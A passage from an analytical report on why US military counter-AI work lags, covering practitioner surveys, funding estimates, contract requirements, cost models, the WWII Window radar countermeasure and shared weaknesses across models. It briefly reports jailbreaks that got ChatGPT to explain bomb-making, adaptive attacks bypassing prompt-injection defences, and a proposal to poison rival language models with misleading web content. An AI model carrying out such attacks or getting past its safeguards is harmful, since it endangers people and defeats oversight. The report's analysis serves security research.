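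The researchers also asked which attack would hurt the organisations most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose physical objects that fool a camera, which the researchers suggest was because none had cars or drones. An army would probably rank the threats differently.

The study includes no start-ups, and its counts are imprecise, with both the list of sectors and the answers about the worst attack adding up to 29. It also predates the wide use of language models, so it can't show how ready anyone is for prompt injection.

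### Newer surveys

A larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found little sign of actual attacks. About 17 per cent said that someone had got round their AI system, but only five people (3.6 per cent) described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. In one of the clearer cases, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work.

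Half of the respondents thought an attack was unlikely in the next 12 months. When asked about their most pressing security problems, they mentioned ordinary computer security more often than attacks on models. This is a reasonable argument for modest spending, at least in business. But victims may not notice a successful attack, and most companies face less capable and less determined enemies than armies do.

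Nearly 29 per cent of the respondents surveyed by Grosse and colleagues claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning, compared with 18 per cent of the organisations surveyed two years earlier. This doesn't prove that awareness had grown, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups for practitioners. One group was for users of a toolkit for testing models against attack, who would be expected to know the subject.

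*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey on the same subject, covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, the people who build models are not the most alert to attacks on them. But the researchers ran six such comparisons, and neither of the two results for security (p = 0.017 and 0.035) meets the threshold of about 0.008 that a standard correction for six tests would require.

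*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026) draws on interviews with 25 staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions. These staff have begun using language models in their work. They recommended safeguards such as running models on their own computers, but had rarely put them in place. Many wanted to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure. Their main worry was that a model would miss a real threat, which can happen without any attack on the model. The study shows that even security specialists are adopting language models faster than they are taking precautions, but those precautions are only partly counter-AI.

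None of these surveys sampled armed forces, and the two largest are four and six years old.

### Less than 1 per cent

The earliest known source for the commission's other figure is a conference remark by Jason Matheny. He told a panel on 4 September 2019 that less than 1 per cent of AI research and development funding was going to AI security, according to C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). The article gives no source or method for the figure and doesn't specify whether he meant the Pentagon's funding, the government's or everyone's.

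Matheny was well placed to make an estimate, as he had directed IARPA and was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He was also an NSCAI commissioner. In 2021 the commission wrote that "it has been estimated" that the share was below 1 per cent, and cited CSET's copy of the news article. This does not make clear that the estimate was a spoken remark by one of the commission's own members.

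Later versions of the figure referred to research rather than funding. In advice to the White House on research strategy, CSET mentioned estimates that less than 1 per cent of AI research dealt with security. Musser's 2023 CSET paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, called for more emphasis on security in publicly funded research. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*, the paper said that adversarial machine learning made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research. A share of academic papers can differ widely from a share of funding, since one project may cost far more than another.

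A rough check suggests Matheny's figure was not absurd. NSCAI estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $1.5 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $15 million. The fiscal 2024 request for DARPA's GARD programme alone was $10 million, or about 0.7 per cent of the total, so one or two more programmes of the same size would have pushed the share above 1 per cent. The total is doubtful, because NSCAI warned of large errors in the budget data behind it. For DARPA alone, the better-supported estimate is a few per cent.

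The figure is believable as one informed person's guess in 2019 that the share of funding was very small, but it isn't reliable as a measurement of that share.

### Officials and former officials

Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, told a defence industry symposium that language models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend". Researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb.

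Jones (2024), in *AI Easier to Exploit Than Expected, Defense Officials Say; Kathleen Hicks Quoted*, reports this alongside a remark by Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, that most commercial systems based on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. The article is dated June 2024, but it presents the Pentagon's November 2023 AI strategy as new, so both remarks probably date from that autumn. The headline compares the models with earlier expectations, but neither official does so in the quoted remarks.

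Hicks was explaining why the department had held back from adopting these models, though she also listed more than 180 possible uses for them. The department has since adopted them widely and they have improved a great deal, so her judgement may no longer apply. Velasquez's judgement has held up better, because adaptive attacks still often succeeded in the experiments of 2025 and 2026.

Jude Sunderbruch, executive director of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, predicted a battle between AI and counter-AI at the Google Defense Forum. He said nothing about funding or readiness, though people sometimes quote his prediction as a warning about the gap. Vergun's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* reports that he expected the battle to raise the question of what is true, which suggests he was thinking at least partly of false information. He was also "very confident" in American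 creativity.

The former CIA official's 2025 article in The Cipher Brief contains the fullest argument that defences are falling behind. The official's main reason is that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to guard against every attack. The official adds that few people understand both security and machine learning, that organisations often keep the two kinds of specialist apart, and that many leaders treat AI like any other software. Defenders therefore react to known attacks instead of preparing for new ones.

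The imbalance is real, but it applies to almost all computer security, and armies have still found ways to make intrusion harder. The imbalance also favours the United States when the country is the attacker. The article's military example, a drone that mistakes marked vehicles for civilian infrastructure, is hypothetical. The official wants more money for research but thinks training and organisation matter more. The official gives no estimate of current spending.

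Siva Kumar and Anderson write that attacks on even the best-protected machine-learning systems succeed about half the time, which is broadly in line with the RobustBench results. They contrast this with a standard for operating systems, under which an attack on a security feature should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. The contrast is a little unfair, because the operating-system figure is a design target and the machine-learning figure comes from tests that favour the attacker.

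### The case that slow adoption is the greater danger

In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. They wrote it in August 2025, a week after the Pentagon moved CDAO from under its top leadership to the research and engineering office. They feared the move would add bureaucracy and signal to the forces that AI was still an experiment.

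Plumb and Horowitz's best example is CJADC2, the Pentagon's command-and-control programme. Engineers worked directly with users, produced a basic working version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb and Horowitz argue that the military doesn't have to choose between speed and responsible use, and that existing rules on human oversight and accountability guard against catastrophe. They call the tools "validated" but don't mention whether anyone had tried to deceive them, and they do not ask for more testing against attack.

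Frustration with slow adoption goes back further. Six years after Project Maven began, CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* contrasted the Pentagon with two Ukrainian volunteers who built software to find camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers within weeks. The paper, based partly on dozens of interviews, found that Pentagon software routinely took years. It quoted Bob Work, the former deputy defence secretary who launched Maven, complaining in 2021 that the department had neither a strategy nor the resources to win. The National Academies study of Air Force testing also described adoption as slow.

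The six questions cover mission, data, computing, talent, user feedback and budget, but not how an opponent might attack the system. The paper also quotes a former Maven official who put the programme's research budget at $257 million a year, about 26 times the last yearly request for GARD. Maven was an outlier, but the comparison is useful because both sums are for research.

Others who want faster adoption do ask for protection. In *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief from about 2020, Sheppard says the department lacked a system for testing the security of AI, which left its products easier to exploit. She wanted the department to pay for such testing because private companies had little reason to. She also asked for counter-AI research, both to protect American systems and to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's. The Federation of American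 Scientists' memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for red-teaming before deployment.

People who say the Pentagon adopts AI too slowly and people who say it neglects counter-AI can both be right. The first group compares the Pentagon with private companies or China, while the second compares the Pentagon's counter-AI work with its own fielding of AI. The two views conflict only if protecting AI systems delays their fielding, in which case the choice is between a vulnerable system now and a hardened one later. The complaint about slow adoption is somewhat weaker since the January 2026 strategy made speed the first priority.

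### Interests and echoes

Almost everyone quoted here has some reason to want others to agree.

| Who | Possible interest | Number offered on AI security |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Members included current and former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which could gain from more AI spending | Two, both borrowed |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Worked for Microsoft, which sells AI and security products | Their own count, 3 of 25 |
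| Siva Kumar and Anderson | Promoting a book on the subject | About half of attacks succeed |
| Grosse and colleagues | Research the subject | Their own count, 3.6 per cent |
| Velasquez | Managed DARPA research money | None |
| Former CIA official | Unclear | None |
| Plumb and Horowitz | Plumb had led CDAO, the office that lost rank | None |
| Sheppard | None obvious | None |

Much of the apparent agreement among these sources goes back to two people, Matheny and Siva Kumar. NSCAI's funding figure came from Matheny, one of its members, and its readiness figure came from Siva Kumar's study. The commission also wrote that attacks were already affecting commercial systems, citing an article by Siva Kumar and a Microsoft colleague. Siva Kumar and Anderson later quoted that sentence as an authoritative warning from the commission.

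The most persuasive opinions come from people who had little to gain from pointing out the weakness. NSCAI's members and Sheppard wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and admitting that nobody was properly testing its security helped those who wanted to slow down. Among those who fear slow adoption, Plumb and Horowitz come closest to claiming that military AI is already well protected, but the safeguards they describe are mainly about human control.

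## Why counter-AI lags

Any of several causes could explain small counter-AI budgets and few attack tests, and more than one may apply. Each would also have other effects, such as contracts that don't mention attack tests or posts that stay unfilled, which help to tell the causes apart. Most public explanations concern hardening one's own AI. Work on defeating an opponent's AI may lag for other reasons, or may not lag at all.

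### Incentives

A programme manager gets credit when a system arrives on time. If an opponent later fools the system, the troops using it are harmed, often after the manager has moved on. For example, if a manager stays for the first three of a drone's fifteen years in service, and an attack is equally likely in any year, four-fifths of the risk comes after the manager has left. But any delay from testing the drone against such attacks comes while the manager is still in the job.

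If incentives were the cause, managers would prioritise qualities that can be seen before delivery and neglect those that become visible only under attack. Protection would get the most support where delivering it is somebody's main job. The public evidence fits both expectations. The January 2026 strategy's criteria for judging projects are speed and use, not resistance to attack. Counter-drone defence, which has its own task force, receives billions in funding.

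In the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) describe similar pressure from outside the Pentagon. They say industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. The Brennan Center calls itself partly an advocacy group and wants tighter oversight of military AI.

People who press for speed also have a serious argument. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that a three-month lead in model quality can disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to use. A manager might skip an attack test because of that argument rather than to advance a career. The documents show what the Pentagon rewards, but not why any particular manager left out a test.

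### Missing requirements

Contractors build what the contract specifies. A tester can check whether a system recognises a tank at 1,000 metres in 95 per cent of images, but can check whether it resists deception only if someone specifies the attacks and how well the system has to perform against them. If missing requirements were a cause of the lag, contracts would have no requirements about attacks, or only ones too vague to enforce.

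Some of the weapons contracts GAO examined in 2021 began with no requirements for ordinary cybersecurity. Defense One's *GAO* (2021) reports that those added later were inconsistent or vague, for example that a system should be "cyber resilient". Contractors told GAO that they couldn't tell from such wording what the government wanted or how to design for it.

The evidence for AI is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. The Pentagon's AI test manual makes test attacks on the model optional. Congress didn't order a security framework for purchased AI until December 2025. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, contractors will have to comply once officials have developed the framework and added it to the defence procurement rules. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that "we have to write better contracts". The Record's *Pentagon grapples with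 securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that he wanted contracts to share risk between the government and companies. He was talking about software that changes constantly and needs regular security updates, which existing contracts handle badly.

No auditor has published a count of AI contracts that require resistance to attack, so it is unknown how much omitting this requirement contributes to the lag. The omission also needs explaining. Whoever wrote the contracts may have been in a hurry or may not have known what to ask for.

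### Research without a buyer

A good tool may go unused after its research programme ends if no other organisation has set aside money for it, as could have happened to GARD's tools. If this happens, one would expect to find finished technology that troops want but no service has budgeted for.

GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports several cases, described by officials in the research and engineering office, in which combatant commands asked for technologies that were ready but the services left them out of their budgets. The office cannot order a service to adopt a technology, and its officials said they had to rely on persuasion. They typically had less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets. Even a service that wants a new technology may need almost two years to get money for a new project, while methods of attack change every few months.

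These officials had an interest in the outcome, because GAO went on to suggest that Congress consider giving them more power over service budgets. Some figures in the same report also count against them. In fiscal 2023, 42 of 50 prototypes from three programmes the office runs moved into a service programme. In fiscal 2024, 11 of 14 prototypes from two of those programmes did.

A rate of about 80 per cent suggests that research does find buyers, but in the largest of these programmes the services typically pay at least half the cost of each project, so a buyer is involved from the start. GARD and SABER, both DARPA programmes, had no publicly known arrangement of that kind.

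The lack of a buyer can also be temporary. For a time, no service clearly wanted to lead the Joint Fires Network, the officials' main example, but the fiscal 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for it and Maven together. A senior official who wants a tool badly enough can evidently get it funded, and no one has publicly done so for counter-AI.

### Defence is harder than attack

Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* quotes the agency as saying, when it announced GARD in 2019, that researchers were "increasingly pessimistic" and sensed that effective defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks. Researchers also had no complete theory of why models are vulnerable.

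Later experiments support the pessimists. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which attacks got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and another in which they got past all eight defences tested. One reason, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, is that training a model on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Image models became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used. This takes more computing time, and the developer still has to guess which kinds of attack an opponent will use.

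Technical difficulty explains why the available defences are weak, but it explains much less about why budgets are small. If difficulty were the main cause, the work would be well funded with disappointing results, but the published sums are small. DARPA treated the difficulty as a reason to start a programme. Difficulty also doesn't explain why so few people test military AI by attacking it, since attacking it is easier than defending it.

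An official can't sensibly demand complete resistance to attack if no company can supply it, and may then demand nothing. This may explain some of the missing requirements.

### Too few specialists

Protecting a military model takes people who understand machine learning, security and the weapon itself. A former CIA official wrote in The Cipher Brief that few people understand even both machine learning and security. A shortage would show up as vacancies, rising pay and contract competitions with few qualified bidders.

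There is little public evidence that a shortage of specialists explains the lag. DARPA received 51 bids for SABER, which suggests that plenty of organisations wanted the work, though some may have planned to hire the specialists after winning. The Pentagon also cut about half the posts at its independent testing office, which it would have been less likely to do if it were desperately short of people who could test AI.

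The Pentagon's planning documents don't show why counter-AI lags. The department keeps roadmaps for 14 critical technologies, but GAO found that only three discussed the workforce in detail.

### Secrecy

Secrecy hides some counter-AI work from outsiders, and it can also cause a real lag if it keeps staff on one programme from learning about a weakness that another programme has already found.

The same weaknesses would then turn up in one system after another. Classification rules blocked such warnings in weapons cybersecurity. It is hard to say whether they do the same for AI, because the Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret. Toh and Ayoub also ask whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check companies' proprietary products. If it doesn't, commercial secrecy could hold back hardening even where everyone involved has a security clearance.

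### No confirmed defeat

Organisations often act on a danger only after it has hurt them. No opponent is publicly confirmed to have defeated an AI-guided weapon by attacking its AI, so officials who want money for counter-AI have no such failure to cite. After a deadly strike on an Iranian school, lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether AI had been used, not whether anyone had tampered with the AI, according to The Record.

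There may be few such cases because opponents have easier methods. Toh and Ayoub write that relatively basic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. An enemy who can stop a drone with a jammer has little reason to study its image recognition. That could change as drones rely less on radio links, since an enemy would then need another way to stop them.

If this explanation is right, spending should jump after the first public defeat. No such defeat has happened, so nobody can yet check this for AI.

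### The case for waiting

Some of the lag may be sensible, because a countermeasure needs a target. In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described the military AI in use as mostly narrow software that helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drones still depended heavily on their pilots. An opponent gains less by fooling a model when a person checks its output. But these systems are already worth attacking. The Carnegie Endowment also credits them with greatly increasing the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran.

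Early defences also go out of date. A force that had fitted the best prompt-injection filter of 2024 to every system would probably have needed to replace it by now.

The argument about money has a formal version. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) summarises a well-known model by Gordon and Loeb, in which an organisation should spend only a small fraction of the loss it expects from a security breach. A simple version shows why. Let *v* be the chance of a successful attack if the defender spends nothing, and *L* the resulting loss, so that the expected loss is *vL*. Suppose that spending *z* lowers the chance to *v*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective each dollar is. The defender then chooses *z* to maximise

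*vL*(1 − e^(−*az*)) − *z*.

If *k* = *avL* is greater than one, the best amount is ln(*k*)/*a*, which as a share of the expected loss is ln(*k*)/*k*. That share is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Otherwise, the best amount is zero.

If there is a 10 per cent chance that attacks will make everything in the narrow fielding total, $13.6 billion, useless, the expected loss is $1.36 billion. The defender should then spend at most about $500 million, or one dollar for every 27 spent on fielding, so a large spending gap could be reasonable. But the narrow count of $4.3 million a year is only 0.3 per cent of the expected loss. In this model, spending that little is right only if protection barely repays its cost or is so effective that very little is enough. The purchase price also understates the loss, since a failure in war can lead to deaths and lost battles.

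*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) notes that Gordon and Loeb's model has no truly adversarial attacker, one who watches the defender and responds. This omission matters a great deal to an army. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who pursues a goal, and finds that the 37 per cent limit no longer holds. The defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, or to spend nothing, and a small change in the system's vulnerability can switch the best choice from one to the other.

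*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a newer model, gives more support for waiting. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds. Here the defender can pay to discover attacks sooner, repair the damage sooner, or both. Extra spending is pointless if the defender is already past the threshold for deterring attack, or if faster discovery and faster repair would each cost at least as much as the losses they prevent. Faster repair can be worth the cost even if attacks succeed as often as before. For the Pentagon, that would favour replacing a deceived model quickly over trying to make every model impossible to deceive.

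#### When waiting fails

Delay stops being cheap when it is hard to add protection later. Suppose protection costs *C* if designers include it from the start and *rC* if they add it afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that the force will need it, and *D* the damage an opponent does before the upgrade is finished. Waiting is cheaper only if

*q*(*rC* + *D*) < *C*.

If a late upgrade costs three times as much as an early one and no damage occurs in the meantime, waiting pays as long as *q* is below one in three. If there is also damage worth seven times *C*, *q* has to be below one in ten.

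GAO's auditors have said that adding cybersecurity to weapons late is harder, more expensive and less effective, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Air Force's CROWS Recognized for Developing Cybersecurity Guidebook*. The same is probably true of adding AI defenses to a drone whose small onboard computer has no room for a more robust model, though it is less true for a language model on a server. Waiting is also risky if an opponent may already be poisoning training data, since a filter added later would not remove what the model has learned.

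None of this is a reason to postpone the attack tests, which cost little compared with buying equipment. Without them, officials can't estimate *q* or *D*, so they can't know whether it is safe to wait.

### Window, the countermeasure both sides held back

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each had a cheap way to confuse the other's radar. Both held it back, Britain under the name Window and Germany under the name Düppel, for fear that the other would copy it.

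Aircraft dropped metal strips cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar so that they gave strong echoes. O'Dell, an RAF officer, explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that strips about 27 centimetres long would affect both the radar inside German fighters and the Würzburg radars that directed the fighters, guns and searchlights. About 2,000 strips looked like one heavy bomber on radar.

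#### The decision to wait

Churchill writes in *The Hinge of Fate* that the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted him to suggest the idea to a defence committee in 1937. Experts were doubtful, and nobody tested it until early 1942. The tests succeeded, and Bomber Command wanted to use it at once, but Fighter Command, which had to defend Britain against German bombers, wanted to keep it secret until there was a defence against it.

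Doubters outside Fighter Command included the home secretary, a senior officer in Bomber Command and Lindemann, who had by then become Lord Cherwell. Jack Furner, who flew as a navigator on the raids, lists them in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003).

O'Dell writes that test results in 1942 so alarmed Hermann Göring that he banned further experiments, even those meant to find a defence. A German timetable described in *Düppel considerations* suggests that the ban was incomplete or short-lived. It lists an October 1942 call for immediate work on a defence, a December order to begin that work, and a January 1943 report from a test station. The timetable seems to date from around December 1943, when officials had reason to show that they had acted early.

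Churchill settled the British argument at a meeting on 22 June 1943. Those present thought Germany's bomber force was declining, so Britain had less to fear if Germany copied Window, and experts expected Window to cut British bomber losses by more than a third. They agreed to use it as soon as German copying could no longer harm the invasion of Sicily. Britain had meanwhile modified its own radars to limit Window's effect on them, and Churchill gave further work on defences the highest priority.

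#### The effect of first use

On the night of 24/25 July 1943, 791 British bombers flew to Hamburg and 12 were lost, according to HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched*. At the mid-1943 average loss rate of about 5 per cent, Britain would have expected to lose about 40. German radar screens showed what looked like 11,000 bombers. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and British listeners heard German controllers panic.

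O'Dell gives the loss rates before and after.

| Raid or period | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, in similar weather | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, 24/25 July 1943, first use of Window | 1.5% |
| The next three Hamburg raids, within ten days | 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17/18 August 1943 | 7% |
| Average over Germany, November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Average over Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
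| Nuremberg, 30/31 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Weather, targets and tactics differed, so these figures do not measure the effect of Window alone. Still, the surprise clearly wore off within weeks. German controllers stopped guiding each fighter to a single bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream. The clouds of foil revealed the stream's route. By early 1944 most night fighters had a new radar on a frequency that Window did not affect. Churchill's claim that losses never returned to their earlier level is hard to reconcile with O'Dell's figures for that winter.

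Window remained useful because it still confused the radars that aimed the guns. On the night of 24/25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers, and radar-guided guns were blamed for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

Churchill thought that Britain had released Window "at about the right time", though he admitted that people still argued about it. Crews died during the delay on raids where Window would have helped, but Britain used the time to prepare its own defences. Germany also held back its version, but was much less ready when Britain moved first. Even so, German engineers demonstrated a modified Würzburg on 10 August, just over two weeks after the first raid. If the timetable is right, the work they had begun the previous winter must have helped.

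#### What carries over to AI

Some people already use Window as a model for counter-AI. In *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (C4ISRNET, 2025), Chuck de Caro, who once worked on information warfare for a Pentagon think tank, proposes that the United States fill the internet with misleading material for Chinese language models to absorb. For example, he suggests naming a new fighter after a celebrity so that searches for it return useless results. He reports no tests of these ideas, whereas the British tested Window before relying on it.

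The fear of imitation does apply to counter-AI. Once an army paints a pattern on its lorries, the enemy can photograph it and use it too. Both sides may also build on the same public models, so an attack that works on one side's system may work on the other's. An army with a good trick therefore has reason to save it for an important battle. This would help explain why there is no confirmed defeat of a military AI system, and it means the lack of one is poor evidence that nobody is capable of it.

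The history also supports treating research and use as separate decisions. Britain could keep Window unused for over a year because it was working on a defense against it. A ban on defensive research, like Göring's, saves almost nothing and leaves a force exposed if the opponent is considering the same technique.

The physics of radar countermeasures carries over less well to AI. Foil strips of one length worked against every German Würzburg radar because the radars all used nearly the same wavelength, while a pattern computed to fool one image model may have little effect on another. Secrecy is also harder to keep now, because researchers publish most methods of attacking AI.

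The largest difference may be how easily the results could be seen. Britain could count its returning bombers and listen to German radio, but a drone that overlooks a lorry may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Attacks on AI will often be as hard to judge as Britain's jamming, earlier in the war, of the radio beams that guided German bombers. British intelligence officers concluded that a modified jammer had worked well. In *Journal 28*, the historian Alfred Price reports that none of the German radio operators he asked decades later remembered hearing the jamming, and that German records showed only four occasions when it had been effective.

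### How well each explanation is supported

The table ranks the explanations by how well public evidence supports each as a cause of the lag. The ranking is a judgement, and the first two are close.

| Explanation | Support | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | Strong for cybersecurity, indirect for AI | AI contracts, including the 44 contracts and agreements GAO has already analysed |
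| Incentives | Strong on what the Pentagon rewards, weak on what managers decided | Monthly reports on the lead projects, and test plans showing what managers dropped to save time |
| Defence is harder than attack | Strong for weak defences, poor for small budgets | SABER's results, and evaluations of GARD's tools |
| No buyer for research | Mixed | The services' budget proposals, and CDAO's records of who uses GARD's tools |
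| Secrecy | Good for hiding work, uncertain for slowing it | Classified test reports, checked for repeated weaknesses |
| No confirmed defeat | Plausible | None until a defeat becomes public |
| Deliberate, reasonable waiting | Good as a justification, weak as an account of what happened | Minutes or memos in which officials weighed the choice |
| Too few specialists | Weak | Vacancy and resignation records, and DARPA's assessments of the 51 SABER bids |

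Reasonable waiting is one of the less likely explanations for the lag, because a decision to wait would normally be recorded. Churchill's meeting of June 1943, for example, produced a list of arguments and an order to work on defences. No public document shows Pentagon officials making a similar choice about counter-AI. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the costs of AI security against its benefits, but the lag already existed by then. A classified decision may exist, most likely about defeating an opponent's AI, where holding back offers the most benefit.

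The easiest first step would be for an auditor to read those 44 contracts and agreements, or just the Pentagon's share, and count how many name an attack the system must withstand. If most do, missing requirements would be a much less likely explanation for the lag. If hardly any do, the auditor could ask the officials who wrote them whether they lacked the time, the knowledge or a method that worked. Their answers would help to separate the incentive, specialist and technical explanations.

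## What the lag means for systems already in service

Armed forces already depend on AI that hardly anyone has attacked in a published test, so users don't know when to expect it to fail. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* cites a former official who supported Project Maven as saying that the project's labelled images suited clear desert skies and that performance dropped in snowy landscapes. A unit that knows this can give its human analysts more of the work in winter, but nobody can warn it about the effect of a paint pattern that hasn't been tested.

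High scores in ordinary tests can hide such weaknesses. CSIS describes a University of Washington experiment in which an image model separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the training pictures showed wolves in snow and huskies without it. The model would have scored very well on a test with similar pictures. An opponent who found a shortcut like this in a military model could fool it by parking vehicles against a misleading background, without repainting them.

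### Slow repairs

Programmers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. To fix a model, its owner usually has to collect new examples, label them, retrain the model and test it again, including checking whether its ordinary performance has dropped. According to CSIS, satellite images require tens of thousands of labelled pictures for each type of object.

The owner may then need new permission to run the model. CSIS found in 2023 that an authorisation to operate routinely took 6 to 18 months and might not cover later updates, which gave programme offices a reason not to update a working system. A few offices had a "continuous" authorisation, which let them release any update that passed agreed automated tests. Organisations using the Air Force's Platform One, a shared software service, reported more than ten updates a day. Hegseth's campaign against "blockers" may have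 made ordinary approvals faster since then.

Retraining also gives the opponent a chance to influence the model. A model that learns from recent battlefield images adapts faster, but the opponent controls part of what those images show. The National Academies committee called this an inherent trade-off. People could check the new images before retraining, but that would slow the repair again.

Until the repair is finished, every copy of the model has the same flaw, which can stop a whole group of vehicles at once, unlike a worn engine part. In May 2025 more than a dozen uncrewed boats malfunctioned during a US Navy exercise off California, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a scathing commentary on the incident, adds that the boats relied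 on the same autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled. Neither account suggests an attack, but an opponent who could trigger such a fault could stop the boats in the same way.

### A fleet of a thousand drones

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared flaw matters. An army has 1,000 attack drones that hit their targets 80 per cent of the time normally and 20 per cent of the time under a working attack on their AI. There is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent has such an attack. The expected number of hits is

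1,000 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 620.

If every drone runs the same model, the army will get either about 800 hits or about 200, with a 30 per cent chance of the lower number. It will never get a result near the average of 620.

If the army divides the fleet equally among four models, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being vulnerable, the average is still 620, but the chance that the attack affects the whole fleet falls to 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent.

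| Models affected | Chance | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 800 |
| One | 41% | 650 |
| Two | 26% | 500 |
| Three | 8% | 350 |
| All four | 0.8% | 200 |

Mixing models protects the army against disaster but makes small losses more frequent, so whether it should prefer the mixed fleet depends on how many hits it needs. If 400 hits would win the battle, the mixed fleet succeeds 92 per cent of the time and the single-model fleet 70 per cent. If the army needs 700 hits, the mixed fleet succeeds only 24 per cent of the time, because a weakness in any one of the four models would leave it short.

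#### What protection is worth

Suppose the army can instead harden the single model, raising its hit rate under attack from 20 to 50 per cent. This adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 expected hits. Without protection, each expected hit costs 1/620 of the price of the fleet, so the extra 90 are worth 14.5 per cent of that price. The army should be willing to pay up to that much for the protection.

The answer depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the opponent has a working attack. The break-even share is 0.3*q* / (0.8 − 0.6*q*).

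| Chance of a working attack | Expected hits, unprotected | Hits added by protection | Break-even share of fleet cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 15 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 30% | 620 | 90 | 14.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| 70% | 380 | 210 | 55% |

Even the lowest share is far above what the published counter-AI contracts represent, although protection included in contractors' prices might make up the difference.

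The army could also spend 14.5 per cent of the fleet's cost on 145 more drones, which would add the same 90 expected hits. Without an attack, the larger fleet would score 916 hits, compared with 800 for the protected fleet. Under attack, it would score 229, compared with 500. An army that mainly fears an attack should therefore buy the protection even at the break-even price.

Two complications reduce the value of protection. If there is an even chance that the opponent's attack is a new kind the protection doesn't cover, the gain falls to 45 hits and the break-even share to 7.3 per cent. Protection may also make the drone worse in normal use. If it lowered the ordinary hit rate from 80 to 72 per cent, about the average loss in tests of protected image models, the gain at *q* = 30 per cent would fall from 90 hits to 34. Below a *q* of about 21 per cent, the army would be better off without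 the protection.

### Why real models share weaknesses

The 0.8 per cent figure requires four independent models, which an army would struggle to find because suppliers often start from the same public models and train them on many of the same pictures of enemy equipment. The National Academies committee warned that an attacker can develop an attack on a model they can access and then use it on one they can't.

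Language models also tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one in three if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the four most accurate models may therefore get four that fail on the same inputs.

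But random choice is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. Even if two models make the same mistakes on an exam, the same attack might not work on both.

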